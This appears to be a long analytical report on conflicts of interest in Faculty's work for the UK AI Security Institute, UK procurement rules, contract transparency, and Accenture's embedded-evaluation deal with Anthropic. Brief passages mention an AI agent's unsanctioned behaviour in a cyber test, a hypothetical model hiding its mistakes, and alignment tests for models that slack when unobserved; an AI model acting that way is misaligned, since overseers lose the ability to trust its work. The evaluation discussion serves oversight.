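Confidentiality could also keep information from reaching the institute, because developers usually require outside testers to keep their findings secret. A Faculty engineer who had found an unpublished weakness for OpenAI might have had to leave it out of the survey. The engineer would have done nothing wrong, but the survey would have been incomplete in the area Faculty knew best. Separating the firm's teams would not solve this problem. The institute would have to get the information from OpenAI itself.

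### Shaping later purchases

The survey contributed to the institute's threat models, which help determine what it tests. A firm contributing to those models could emphasise threats that its own tools detect well. For the firm to benefit, the institute would have to base a purchase on that advice, and the firm would need a head start in competing for the contract.

Faculty had an opportunity to do this, but there is little sign that it did. It has no known contract with the institute after the December 2024 order, and DSIT must have planned that order before it received most of the survey's results.

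Faculty has tried more openly to influence the institute's general approach. In an early 2024 article that Faculty republished on its website, chief executive Marc Warner argued that Britain should concentrate on setting global standards for AI testing. He thought the institute could end up "on the hook" for checking a great many models if it tried to do all the vetting itself.

If the institute took that advice, private testers would probably get more work. Warner's argument is still reasonable, since no single public body can test every model. He made it publicly, in an article that described Faculty as a company assisting the institute, so readers could take his commercial interest into account. That is harder to do when a firm gives advice in an unpublished report.

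### The arguments for and against Faculty

Most of the public argument comes from a January 2025 Guardian report, which Rainbow Radio reprinted as *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025). Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, raised the most precise concerns. He said companies supporting the institute "need to avoid organisational conflicts of interest" from their other government work and their wider AI business. He thought a company with interests as broad as Faculty's had to explain how it kept its advice unbiased and avoided exploiting what it learned.

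He was right to put these questions to Faculty, because only the company knows its full list of clients and which employees work for each. He did not accuse it of misconduct. Taken literally, his demand that firms avoid such conflicts would rule out many capable suppliers, because several other specialists the institute hired had also worked for AI developers. It would be more realistic to demand that firms disclose each conflict and that the institute limit the harm those conflicts could do.

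Natalie Bennett, a Green Party peer, objected to one company winning many government AI contracts while also testing language models for the institute. She described this as "not so much 'poacher turned gamekeeper' as doing both roles at the same time".

Her point about timing is good. The US agencies also considered a conflict more likely when a contractor's employees work for a regulator and a company it regulates at the same time. But the comparison with poaching doesn't fit most of Faculty's government contracts. Building a collection of lesson materials for the education department gives Faculty little reason to hide a weakness in a chatbot. The comparison fits Faculty's work for OpenAI better, but Bennett did not mention that work in the remarks the Guardian quoted.

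She also complained of a "revolving door" between industry and government, citing gas company staff on loan to work on energy policy. This part of her criticism looks stronger now that Faculty is publicly known to have lent an employee to DSIT.

Politico had reported experts' concerns about a possible conflict of interest before the Guardian published its drone story. The Guardian mentioned this in one sentence, without naming the experts or giving their reasoning. The mention is evidence that the concern predates the drone story, but it does not strengthen the argument that a conflict exists.

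The government had already defended its choice of Faculty, saying in a statement the Guardian quoted without a date that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". This narrow claim is accurate, because Faculty does not train large general-purpose models. That is an advantage, because if the institute had hired Google to look for faults in OpenAI's models, Google would have been judging a competitor.

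But the statement addresses only one source of bias, and a company that resells a model also has a commercial interest in it. The government would have had a stronger defence if it had acknowledged Faculty's ties to OpenAI and explained how officials dealt with them. DSIT declined to comment for the Guardian's report, saying it would not discuss individual commercial contracts.

Faculty answered that governments and model developers trusted it because it had worked on AI safety for a decade. A long record is good evidence of competence but not of independence, and being trusted by both sides also creates the conflict. However, a tester caught favouring a client would find it hard to sell its opinion to any government again, so Faculty stands to lose more than the institute's modest fees.

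This incentive is weaker when mistakes are hard to detect. If Faculty left a weakness out of the survey, the institute might never find out, or might assume the omission was an oversight.

Faculty also cited "rigorous ethical policies and internal processes". It did not say whether these kept its work for the institute separate from its work for developers, which is what Sanchez-Graells wanted to know. The Guardian quoted the phrase alongside Faculty's statement that it followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines on AI, so the phrase may refer mainly to the company's military work.

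### Whether defence work biases the testing

For a defence contract to bias a test, the military customer or Faculty's defence team would have to benefit from a particular result. It is hard to see such a benefit in the safeguards survey, which was about people misusing commercial language models, while the drone work was about recognising and tracking objects in camera images. The Ministry of Defence would gain nothing if the institute underestimated how easily a criminal could get round a chatbot's refusals and, if anything, would want to know.

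A stronger link is possible in other kinds of testing. Suppose Faculty built a planning tool for the army on top of a general-purpose model and then tested that model for the institute. A bad result could threaten the army contract, so Faculty would have a reason to play it down. The institute also studies whether humans can keep control of AI systems, and a company that sells autonomous technology might be too quick to believe that they can. No published information shows Faculty in either position.

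Faculty says it works only with Britain's allies. If that is right, it also avoids a danger the US agencies give as an example, in which a national security contractor works for a foreign government with opposing interests.

The more persuasive objection to the defence work is ethical. On this view, no company should help build autonomous weapons, and a public body responsible for AI safety should not give money or prestige to one that does. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to seek an international agreement on how humanitarian law applies to lethal drones. The Green Party has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Bennett's complaint that the government had not fully committed to keeping a human "in the loop" is part of this debate.

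That objection is about weapons policy, so neither a perfectly accurate survey nor keeping Faculty's defence and safety staff apart would answer it. People who think the armed forces should use AI, under proper control, may see no problem. Evidence about the quality of the institute's tests cannot settle this disagreement.

### What UK law required

*The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* governed all of Faculty's known orders from the institute. Regulation 24 required buyers to take appropriate measures to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest "arising in the ...", which broadly means the process of choosing a supplier.

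Regulation 24 applied at least to staff of the buyer, or of a firm running the purchase for it, who could influence the outcome and had a financial or other personal interest in it. Sanchez-Graells stressed in *Conflicts of interest under reg 24* (2015) that this was only a minimum definition. The regulation would clearly have covered an official who owned Faculty shares and helped to choose the company. It is much less clear whether it covered a supplier whose client made the products the supplier was to examine, because that conflict affects the work rather than the fairness of the competition.

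Other parts of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* went further:

- Regulation 41 dealt with firms that had helped to prepare a purchase. The buyer had to stop them distorting the competition, for example by giving other bidders the same information.
- Regulation 57 allowed a buyer to exclude a bidder when less drastic measures could not remedy a conflict.
- Regulation 58 allowed a buyer to treat a bidder as lacking the necessary professional ability if its conflicting interests might harm its performance of the contract.

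Regulation 58 came closest to addressing the worry about Faculty and OpenAI, but it allowed buyers to act and did not require them to. Buyers also applied it when checking whether suppliers were qualified, which on a dynamic purchasing system happens when a firm joins the list, before anyone knows which jobs it will bid for. The timing matters because a client that is irrelevant to most AI contracts could be very relevant to a survey of safeguards.

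*Reg. 24 (PCR 2015)*, the government's training material for officials on Procurement Pathway, also advised buyers to keep monitoring for conflicts after signing, during the performance and management of the contract. DSIT may have done this for Faculty, but it has not published any account of it.

The *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) replaced the regulations in February 2025 for new purchases. Buyers must now take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts and to prevent them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. In the *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), officials set out the main changes:

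- A buyer must prepare a written conflicts assessment and confirm in its public notices that it has done so. It need not publish the assessment.
- The duty covers ministers explicitly. Officials also list special advisers, outside experts and staff on loan from private firms among the people who may need checking.
- A buyer must exclude a supplier if a conflict gives it an unfair advantage that nobody can remove, or if it refuses to take the steps required of it. Exclusion on this ground used to be optional.
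- The buyer must consider how things look. If a reasonable person would wrongly suspect a conflict, it must record what it will do to show that there is none.

If a similar case arose under the Act, DSIT would have to consider whether a Faculty employee on loan could influence the purchase. It would also have to act if Faculty's advice on one contract gave the company an unfair advantage in bidding for another. The law has become stricter, but it still concentrates on fairness between bidders and would do less about a biased survey. The Act defines a conflict by the interests of ministers or of people acting for the buyer, and a contractor that only reports on AI models is not usually choosing a supplier.

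The law firm Trowers & Hamlins noted in July 2026 that the Act itself left open what "all reasonable steps" means in practice. Examples in the official guidance include removing someone with a conflict of interest from the purchase, having more than one person assess bids and bringing in an independent observer. These steps would protect the choice of supplier, but none would involve checking the supplier's findings afterwards.

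### What the contract required

The government's standard contract terms address the supplier's own interests more directly. Under the Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2020), written for a similar purchasing system, a supplier must keep itself and its staff out of actual or potential conflicts of interest and promptly report any that arise. The buyer may then end the contract or take other steps. The service's *Joint Schedule 1 (Definitions)* says a conflict exists when, in the buyer's reasonable opinion, the supplier's financial or personal duties conflict with its duties to the buyer.

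This definition is wide enough to cover Faculty's relationship with OpenAI. It also gives the department the final say, within reason, on whether a conflict exists. But the department depends on the supplier to report conflicts, and a company that believes its processes are adequate may conclude that it has nothing to disclose.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added no special terms for the safeguards survey to its *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024). It could have listed developers whose systems Faculty must not assess, or barred Faculty's survey staff from working for OpenAI during the survey. It may have put such conditions in the unpublished specification.

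The order included a schedule for Faculty's key staff. If it named the main people on the job, officials could have asked which of them also worked for AI developers. This would have taken little effort and required no change to the law.

### Ways to reduce the risk

Disclosure is the simplest remedy. The US agencies proposed that bidders declare any relevant interests, explain how they would deal with them and update the declaration if something changed. DSIT could ask each bidder for a list of the AI developers it had worked for in the past two years, with dates and fees. A firm bound by confidentiality might get permission to share the list with officials privately.

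Disclosure helps the institute decide how far to trust a result, though it does not make anyone less biased. A researcher who knew that Faculty resold OpenAI's models could check the part of the survey about those models first.

Separated teams are most useful for protecting information, because a consultant who never sees the institute's threat models cannot give them to a client. The US agencies' version of a "firewall" can include separate offices, restricted computer access, separate pay arrangements and individual non-disclosure agreements.

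Separating teams is less effective against bias, because both teams belong to the same company and its managers want to keep both customers. The US agencies warned that a firewall that only limits information sharing may not be enough when a related company has an interest in the result. Separation may also be impractical for a small group of specialists. Faculty advertises that its safety team has tested models for national institutes and for leading developers, which suggests that any separation was between individuals within one team.

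Excluding every firm that has a developer as a client would remove the conflict, but it would not be worth the loss of expertise. The institute would lose many of the people who have tested advanced models, and might have to rely on firms that were independent mainly because they had little experience. The US agencies would have allowed disqualification for possible bias only when milder measures could not protect the government.

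A narrower exclusion would work better. Faculty could have surveyed every system except those of its clients, while one of its two subcontractors or another firm surveyed the clients' systems. The US agencies also suggested this arrangement, provided that the conflicted company had no influence over the other firm's work. That condition matters because an officially independent subcontractor would offer little protection if Faculty edited the subcontractor's chapter.

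The institute could prevent firms from shaping later contracts by barring, for a fixed period, whoever writes a threat model from bidding for the resulting tests. But a £298,630 survey would be much less attractive if it ruled a company out of a contract several times that size, and the best firms might not bid for it.

Using several suppliers offers protection only if their work overlaps. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations in 2023, but if each did a different job, none of the work would get a second opinion. Two firms would have to examine at least some of the same systems without seeing each other's work. If Faculty found four weaknesses in an OpenAI system and a second firm found nine, the institute would know to investigate the difference.

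Hiring a second firm to repeat the whole safeguards survey would have cost about £300,000 more, less than 0.5 per cent of the institute's annual funding. Repeating only a sample would have cost less. The second firm should preferably have different clients, since two companies that both depend on OpenAI could omit the same things.

Doing the work in-house avoids the problem of a company serving two customers, but the institute has trouble recruiting. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, according to The Star, and many have turned down packages worth millions from AI companies. Employees can also have conflicts of interest, since they may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one later. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict. But a department can more easily require its own officials to declare and sell shares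 than persuade a consultancy to give up a client.

The institute would get the most from its limited staff by keeping decisions that require judgement in-house. A contractor could collect every published attack on a given system, using rules set in advance, while officials decided which were serious and what to test next. The institute seems to have done some of this already with its threat models, although its researchers would have found it harder to notice a missing entry in Faculty's survey than a distorted one.

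Some risk would remain after all these steps, and accepting it can be reasonable. Under the US proposal, officials could accept a risk of bias if the benefit of hiring the firm outweighed the risk and they had enough oversight to manage it. They could not accept an unfair advantage in a competition on those grounds. Given the shortage of experienced testers in 2024, DSIT could make a fair case for accepting a risk of bias in hiring Faculty. It would need to show that officials knew about the ties to OpenAI, considered what could go wrong and had someone check the affected work.

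## What the public can find out about the contracts

Anyone can look up who won most of the institute's contracts, when and for how much. It is much harder to find out what the contractors delivered, whether officials were satisfied, and what officials did about a supplier's other clients. This is partly because the law deals mostly with how a department chooses a supplier and what it pays. DSIT also published some notices that contained very little information, and may have published at least one far too late.

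### Who answers for a contractor's work

Private contractors such as Faculty are accountable to the institute, but they have no general duty to answer questions about their government work, so the public has to go through the government to learn more. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a public body. It does not apply to Faculty directly, but it does cover records that a company holds on a department's behalf.

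The institute is not a separate legal entity. DSIT described it in notices as a "directorate", meaning a division of the department, so requests for its records went to DSIT. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, answered to MPs on the Public Accounts Committee for its spending. Ministers answered to Parliament for the whole department, including contracts they had no part in awarding.

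In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided DSIT's work among other departments. A government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The institute now sits in that department's Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, leads the office, according to Markson's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026).

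The fact sheet does not mention contracts that DSIT had already signed. A department that takes over a team normally gets its files too, but someone asking about a 2023 contract may first have to find out who now holds the record.

### What a department must publish

The 2015 procurement regulations covered all of Faculty's known orders and gave departments two main duties for contracts of this size. A department had to send an award notice to Find a Tender within 30 days, although if it bought through a dynamic purchasing system, it could group its notices and send them within 30 days of the end of each quarter. It also had to publish the supplier's name, the date, the value and a few other facts on Contracts Finder within a reasonable time.

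Government policy goes further, and since 2011 ministers have expected central departments to publish the text of contracts worth more than £10,000, with sensitive passages removed. The penalties for publishing late are weak, though. In February 2021 the High Court ruled that the Health Secretary had acted unlawfully by publishing pandemic contracts late, but it did not void the contracts.

The Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, requires more notices:

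- Before a direct award, the department must publish a notice explaining why it is not holding a competition.
- It must announce the winner before signing and publish the contract's details within 30 days afterwards.
- For most contracts worth more than £5 million, it must publish a copy of the contract, set performance targets and report on them at least once a year.
- It must generally give notice of a substantial change before making it, and publish another notice when the contract ends.

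Advance notice would have mattered most for Faculty's two direct awards, because other firms could have challenged the claim that only Faculty could do the work. The £5 million rule would not have affected Faculty's priced orders, since the largest was worth about £1 million.

The reform is also taking effect slowly. The old law generally still covers purchases made through systems set up under it, and the institute has often used one such system, RM6200. In July 2025, just over four months after the Act took effect, DSIT was still using the old form for Rethink Priorities' £5 million contract.

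### The one-sentence notice of 2023

DSIT published Faculty's first contract on 4 October 2023, 29 days after the award, according to Contracts Finder (2023). The work had a month left, so in principle someone could have asked about it before it ended.

Members of the public would have learned little from the notices. In the Find a Tender notice, officials used the same sentence, about "a unique capability Faculty have", for both the short and the full description. Award notices were supposed to give the nature and extent of the services, but "AI Safety Research Services" gives only a rough idea of the nature and doesn't indicate the extent. The Contracts Finder entry probably met the rules, but only because they required little beyond a name, a date and a price.

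Careless filing also made the contract harder to find. Officials called the supplier "Faculty LTD" on one site and left out its company number on the other, so a search for Faculty Science Limited could miss the contract.

### Three notices in one day

DSIT published three versions of the notice on 13 November 2024, two days after work on the safeguards survey began. Contracts Finder marks the first as replaced and labels its replacement an "Opportunity", which usually means the work is still open to bids, although bidding had closed in September. The second version repeats the first description. The third (Contracts Finder, 2024) has a much fuller description and a maximum value of £900,000 instead of £600,000.

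The changes look like officials correcting a form, since the final version is more informative than the first and the price Faculty won, £298,630, stayed the same throughout. But DSIT gave no reason for raising the maximum by half. It had documented changes to earlier contracts more carefully. In Pattern Labs' notice, it recorded the date of an amendment and the new price and end date. When it changed Gryphon Scientific's contract, it issued a separate notice on Find Tender, *Variation to "Analysis and Research"* (2024).

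The published order form has larger gaps, and most of the missing information was never in it. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner* (2024) refers to separate schedules for the deliverables, the price breakdown and the key staff, but the file does not contain them. Officials also removed the names of the two sides' representatives, and the copy listed in BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) has "redacted" in its file name.

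A missing contract schedule is worse for the reader than a redacted page, because the reader can't tell whether officials withheld it for good reason or forgot to attach it. A redaction shows that somebody decided to withhold something, and the reader can challenge that decision.

One of the missing schedules lists the information the parties agreed to treat as commercially sensitive, so it would show what Faculty wanted to keep secret and perhaps for how long. Another, headed "Transparency Reports", normally requires the supplier to draft public reports on subjects such as its performance, charges and subcontractors. The standard wording gives the supplier three months to submit the first drafts, by which time the survey would have been more than half finished. No such report on Faculty's work has come to light.

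### The late notice for the evaluation fund

The notice for the £2.3 million evaluation fund, run by Smarter Society, is much later than the institute's other notices. The table gives the date of each contract's Contracts Finder notice, except for Rethink Priorities, where it gives the date of the Find a Tender notice.

| Contract | Awarded | Notice published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Faculty, summit research | 5 Sep 2023 | 4 Oct 2023 | 29 days |
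| Faculty, four research subjects | 1 Jan 2024 | 16 Jan 2024 | 15 days |
| Pattern Labs, attacks and defences | 17 Sep 2024 | 14 Oct 2024 | 27 days |
| Faculty, safeguards survey | 16 Oct 2024 | 13 Nov 2024 | 28 days |
| Smarter Society, evaluation fund | 21 Oct 2024 | 9 Oct 2025 | 353 days |
| Rethink Priorities, cyber and autonomy | 1 Jul 2025 | 3 Jul 2025 | 2 days |

It is unclear whether DSIT published an earlier version. The October 2025 page does not link to one, but the final notice for Faculty's survey does not link to its two predecessors either.

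The reference numbers suggest that an official opened the fund's record in late 2024, if the site numbers purchases in order. Each reference number has two parts, the first apparently identifying the purchase and the second the particular notice. The first part was 404565 for Faculty's contract of January 2024 and 460119 for its survey that November, a rise of about 55,000 in ten months. For the fund it was 461150, only about 1,000 above the survey. DSIT may have published a notice in late 2024 and replaced it a year later, or the official may have left a draft unfinished.

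If the 2025 notice was the first, DSIT broke the rules by a wide margin. Even with quarterly grouping, it had to publish an award notice by the end of January 2025. The notice appeared more than six months after the contract ended, so nobody outside government could have used it to ask who was receiving the money while the fund was still paying for tests.

### The case for secrecy

DSIT would not talk to the Guardian about individual contracts, according to the copy of the newspaper's article on Rainbow Radio. Faculty cited confidentiality agreements about its defence work, according to Times of Chitral's *Concerns Raised Over Faculty AI's Work with Defense Industry* (2025), so they are not evidence that Faculty refused to discuss its work for the institute.

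There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. The safeguards survey described ways to attack commercial AI systems, and it would be useful to criminals if it included unfixed weaknesses.

AI developers also show the institute unreleased models and private details of their defences. They do so voluntarily, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a company whose trade secrets leaked could stop cooperating.

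Tests can lose their value if they become public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question and its marking guide might end up in a model's training data. The model could then score well from memory, and the institute would have to pay somebody to write new questions.

Suppliers have a weaker case for keeping their daily rates secret. Rivals could use the rates to undercut a supplier, but the rates become less useful to them each year.

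These are reasons to withhold findings, test questions and code, but they do not justify describing a contract in only one sentence. Pattern Labs was hired to build working attacks on AI systems, which is at least as sensitive as cataloguing them. Yet DSIT's notice listed the expected outputs, including reports on new attacks, computer code and experiments. The copy of the notice on TenderBase (2024) also describes how the company's researchers would work with the institute's staff.

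DSIT could have published more about Faculty's work, including the number of bids, what each subcontractor did, and whether Faculty delivered on time. It could also have disclosed whether any system in the survey belonged to a Faculty client and, if so, what officials did about it, without naming the client. None of this would have helped an attacker or given a model the answers to a test.

It is harder to decide whether to withhold the names of the AI systems, because naming an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans. A product already on sale needs much less protection, and the AI Security Institute names models in its own publications, such as a September 2026 post on simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two years after the survey, its specification probably needs few deletions.

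The institute has been frank about some of its own failures, which are surely more sensitive than a subcontractor's role in a finished survey. It published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its cyber tests, then a post on the security changes it had made and those it still planned. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about that incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic.

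The institute has been less open about what its contractors contribute. It has not publicly credited Faculty or Pattern Labs with any particular finding, though it may treat other suppliers differently. It could have security reasons for not naming a firm, but readers could judge a result better if it said whether an outside company wrote the questions and whether that company also worked for the model's developer.

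### Parliamentary questions and information requests

MPs asked DSIT at least three questions about Faculty in February and March 2025. Feryal Clark described a £2,344,378 contract that matches none of the institute's orders. It was probably for a Counter Dis-Information Platform, because *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, a page on the tender-tracking site Stotles, lists exactly that value for the platform. This would also explain why one MP asked Clark about Faculty's "monitoring software".

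The MP who requested the "November 2024" contract may have meant the platform, which was listed at about that time, or the safeguards survey, which began that month. Clark answered about the platform. When asked more broadly whether the department had met Faculty, Clark referred to "DSIT's contract with Faculty AI", as if there were only one, although the survey was still running. Officials may simply have looked up the contract that was in the news, but Parliament received an incomplete answer.

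A better question would have quoted the order's reference number, con_6894, and asked for its specification. The same wording would work in a freedom of information request. No such request about Faculty's work for the institute is publicly known. The government could refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial harm, but in both cases it would normally have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. Faculty could not veto disclosure, because the government's standard terms leave the decision to the department.

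### Committees and auditors

Select committees can press harder than individual MPs, but they have had trouble getting meetings with the institute. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

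The institute gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as four AI developers and two groups of former employees with concerns about their companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

 The former employees had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, and the developers' representatives answered questions about how they work with the institute.

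In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models and of independent checks on safety claims. None of these gaps involves the institute's own suppliers. If Parliament created a right of access to models, the argument that openness might drive developers away would be much weaker.

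It has also been less clear since July 2026 which committee should examine the contracts. Byrne's committee oversees the business department, but the institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Narayan, the AI minister, holds a post in both departments.

A dispute over Matt Clifford shows that a committee can obtain details by asking precise questions. When Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing the research agency ARIA, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what conflict-of-interest assessment the government had made. McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied two weeks later with the dates of the assessment and the restrictions on Clifford. The restrictions included a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic until he left, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying them.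 The government could give a similar account of how it handled Faculty's ties to OpenAI without revealing anything about a model.

The National Audit Office audits every department's accounts and also examines whether spending was good value, according to its *DSIT overview 2023-24* (2024). It published its audit of DSIT's 2025–26 accounts on 16 July 2026, according to its *Science and innovation* page. An audit of accounts tests whether the figures are reliable, and would not normally judge whether a £1 million research contract produced anything useful.

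There is no known value-for-money study of the institute's suppliers. The Public Accounts Committee has followed up its report on how government departments use AI, but that work does not cover how the institute buys its tests. In May 2026, DSIT's permanent secretary told the committee that most of the deadlines had slipped, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The auditors examined three of Faculty's pandemic contracts in 2020, and they could ask for the same kinds of records on Faculty's two direct awards from the institute.

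## Accenture's purchase of Faculty and its work for Anthropic

Anthropic has hired Faculty to evaluate its models from inside the company, under an agreement announced in September 2026. Accenture, which now owns Faculty, trains its own staff to use those models and sells services built on them. This conflict of interest is more serious than any known from Faculty's work for the institute, although the new role should give Faculty a much closer view of how a developer works. Faculty has no known current contract with the institute.

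### The sale

In January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, reportedly for more than $1 billion. At $1.35 to the pound, $1 billion is about £740 million, or nearly 18 times Faculty's sales in the year to March 2025. Faculty was still losing money, so Accenture was presumably paying for staff and software it could use for its own, far larger set of customers.

Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford probably did not profit from this price, because of the terms on which they had already given up their shares.

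Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, became Accenture's chief technology officer. Chief technology officers usually help decide which suppliers' technology a company adopts, so Warner may have a say in how widely Accenture uses Claude, the Anthropic family of models that Faculty evaluates.

Anyone judging Faculty's independence in 2024 had to consider its clients, such as OpenAI. Accenture's clients now matter too, because Accenture controls Faculty's budget.

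### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a client of Faculty when Accenture agreed to buy the firm, but Accenture's own ties to Anthropic were much larger. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that it would form a joint business group with Accenture and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture would also offer Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to tens of thousands of its developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this the tool's largest deployment so far.

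The companies also planned to sell products together. The first would help heads of information technology measure their savings from Claude Code and spread its use. They planned others for banks, health care, drug research and government, including AI agents to guide citizens through public services. Accenture now advertises Cyber.AI, a computer-security platform it launched with Anthropic.

Suppose Faculty found that Claude sometimes hides its mistakes during long tasks. A bank considering one of the joint products might put off buying it, and Accenture would lose the installation fees. Faculty's managers would know the finding could hurt Accenture's sales, so they could feel pressure to soften it even if nobody at Accenture told them to.

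Accenture also has a reason to find such faults and have Anthropic fix them, because the bank would blame Accenture, which installed Claude, for any expensive error the model made. Accenture has less reason to publish the faults.

Accenture does not rely on one developer either. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The AI industry's answer to weak returns is consultants* that Accenture and Google Cloud also plan to train up to 1,000 engineers to install Google's Gemini Enterprise for clients. These deals make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but they also mean that Faculty, which has inside access to Anthropic, belongs to a group that sells models from Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic therefore has its own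 reasons to worry about where Faculty's knowledge might go, much as the institute had in 2024.

### The agreement of September 2026

The agreement followed an essay from earlier that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as writing that the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess "alignment", the extent to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

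On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would do embedded evaluation, with Faculty leading the work. Faculty is to evaluate and red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. It has already worked on red-teaming and safeguards for the institute. In an alignment assessment, evaluators might give a model a tedious task, suggest that nobody will check the result, and see whether the model still does the task properly.

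Anthropic said it chose Accenture for its understanding of how businesses use AI in practice (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). That knowledge could be valuable, since some faults may appear only when someone connects a model to a company's payroll or customer records. But Accenture gained much of this knowledge, its best qualification for the job, by installing AI for paying customers, and that business also creates its conflict of interest.

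Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), called this a commitment, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. Accenture's $1 billion is its own spending, and Anthropic's may fund more than Faculty's work, so neither figure is the fee for testing Claude.

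Spread evenly over five years, Anthropic's $1 billion share would be $200 million a year, or about £150 million, which is more than twice the institute's annual funding. If a tenth of that went to Faculty, the firm would receive about £15 million a year. The published prices for all its work for the institute total £1.84 million.

Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in after-hours trading on the news. Its annual sales are around $70 billion, so the fees alone can hardly explain the rise. Investors may have been more interested in closer ties with Anthropic, or in the chance to sell evaluations to other developers.

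Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In the same announcement, it said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). In a pooled system, several developers might pay into a fund and a separate body would choose the evaluators, so that no developer could drop an evaluator for writing an unwelcome report.

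Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, though the admission doesn't make Faculty any more independent. Governments already pay for some evaluation, as Britain does through the institute, but evaluators who work inside the developers have no public source of money.

### What embedded evaluators may see and report

Outside testers usually get a finished or nearly finished model for a limited time, as OpenAI's testers did with o1. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees.

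Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of hacking ability, and then reports a score of 46. An outside tester could repeat the test, but an embedded evaluator could also find out whether staff had run it five times and reported the lowest score, or had stopped the model from using helpful tools.

It is less clear what Faculty may do with such a discovery. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can report incidents and better inform the public about risks and benefits. But it also says there are no standards yet for what information evaluators should receive or how they should report their findings, and that many details are undecided. The announcement therefore does not establish how far Faculty may publish criticism that Anthropic disputes.

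The best guide is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that partnered with the Taskforce in 2023 under the name ARC Evals. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

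Some redaction is reasonable, because a report could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. But Anthropic could come to treat embarrassing findings as sensitive. A sensible safeguard would be to let evaluators say publicly that Anthropic had removed something, and whether the removal changed their conclusions. Faculty's terms may differ from METR's.

In the October update, Anthropic also said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it is evaluating and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of its sales. Operational dependence is a more serious concern because Accenture has been giving Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers, who could switch to another tool, but not quickly or cheaply.

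### How the deal compares with the Forum's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that evaluate AI, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter welcomes embedded evaluation and sets five minimum conditions for it. It does not mention Accenture, but the table compares the deal with each condition.

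| The Forum's condition | Accenture's deal with Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and have no other significant business with the developer | Not met, because of the joint business group and products |
| The developer uses several evaluators with different expertise | Met in outline, since Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio |
| Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms | Unclear, because Anthropic says reporting standards do not exist yet |
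| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Doubtful, because Anthropic pays directly, although the companies plan to invest for five years |
| Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees | Possibly met, as Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's" |

The failure on independence is clear. In December 2025, Anthropic described itself as one of Accenture's "select strategic partners". Accenture might argue that its business with Anthropic is small beside its total sales, but it would be odd to call such a partnership insignificant.

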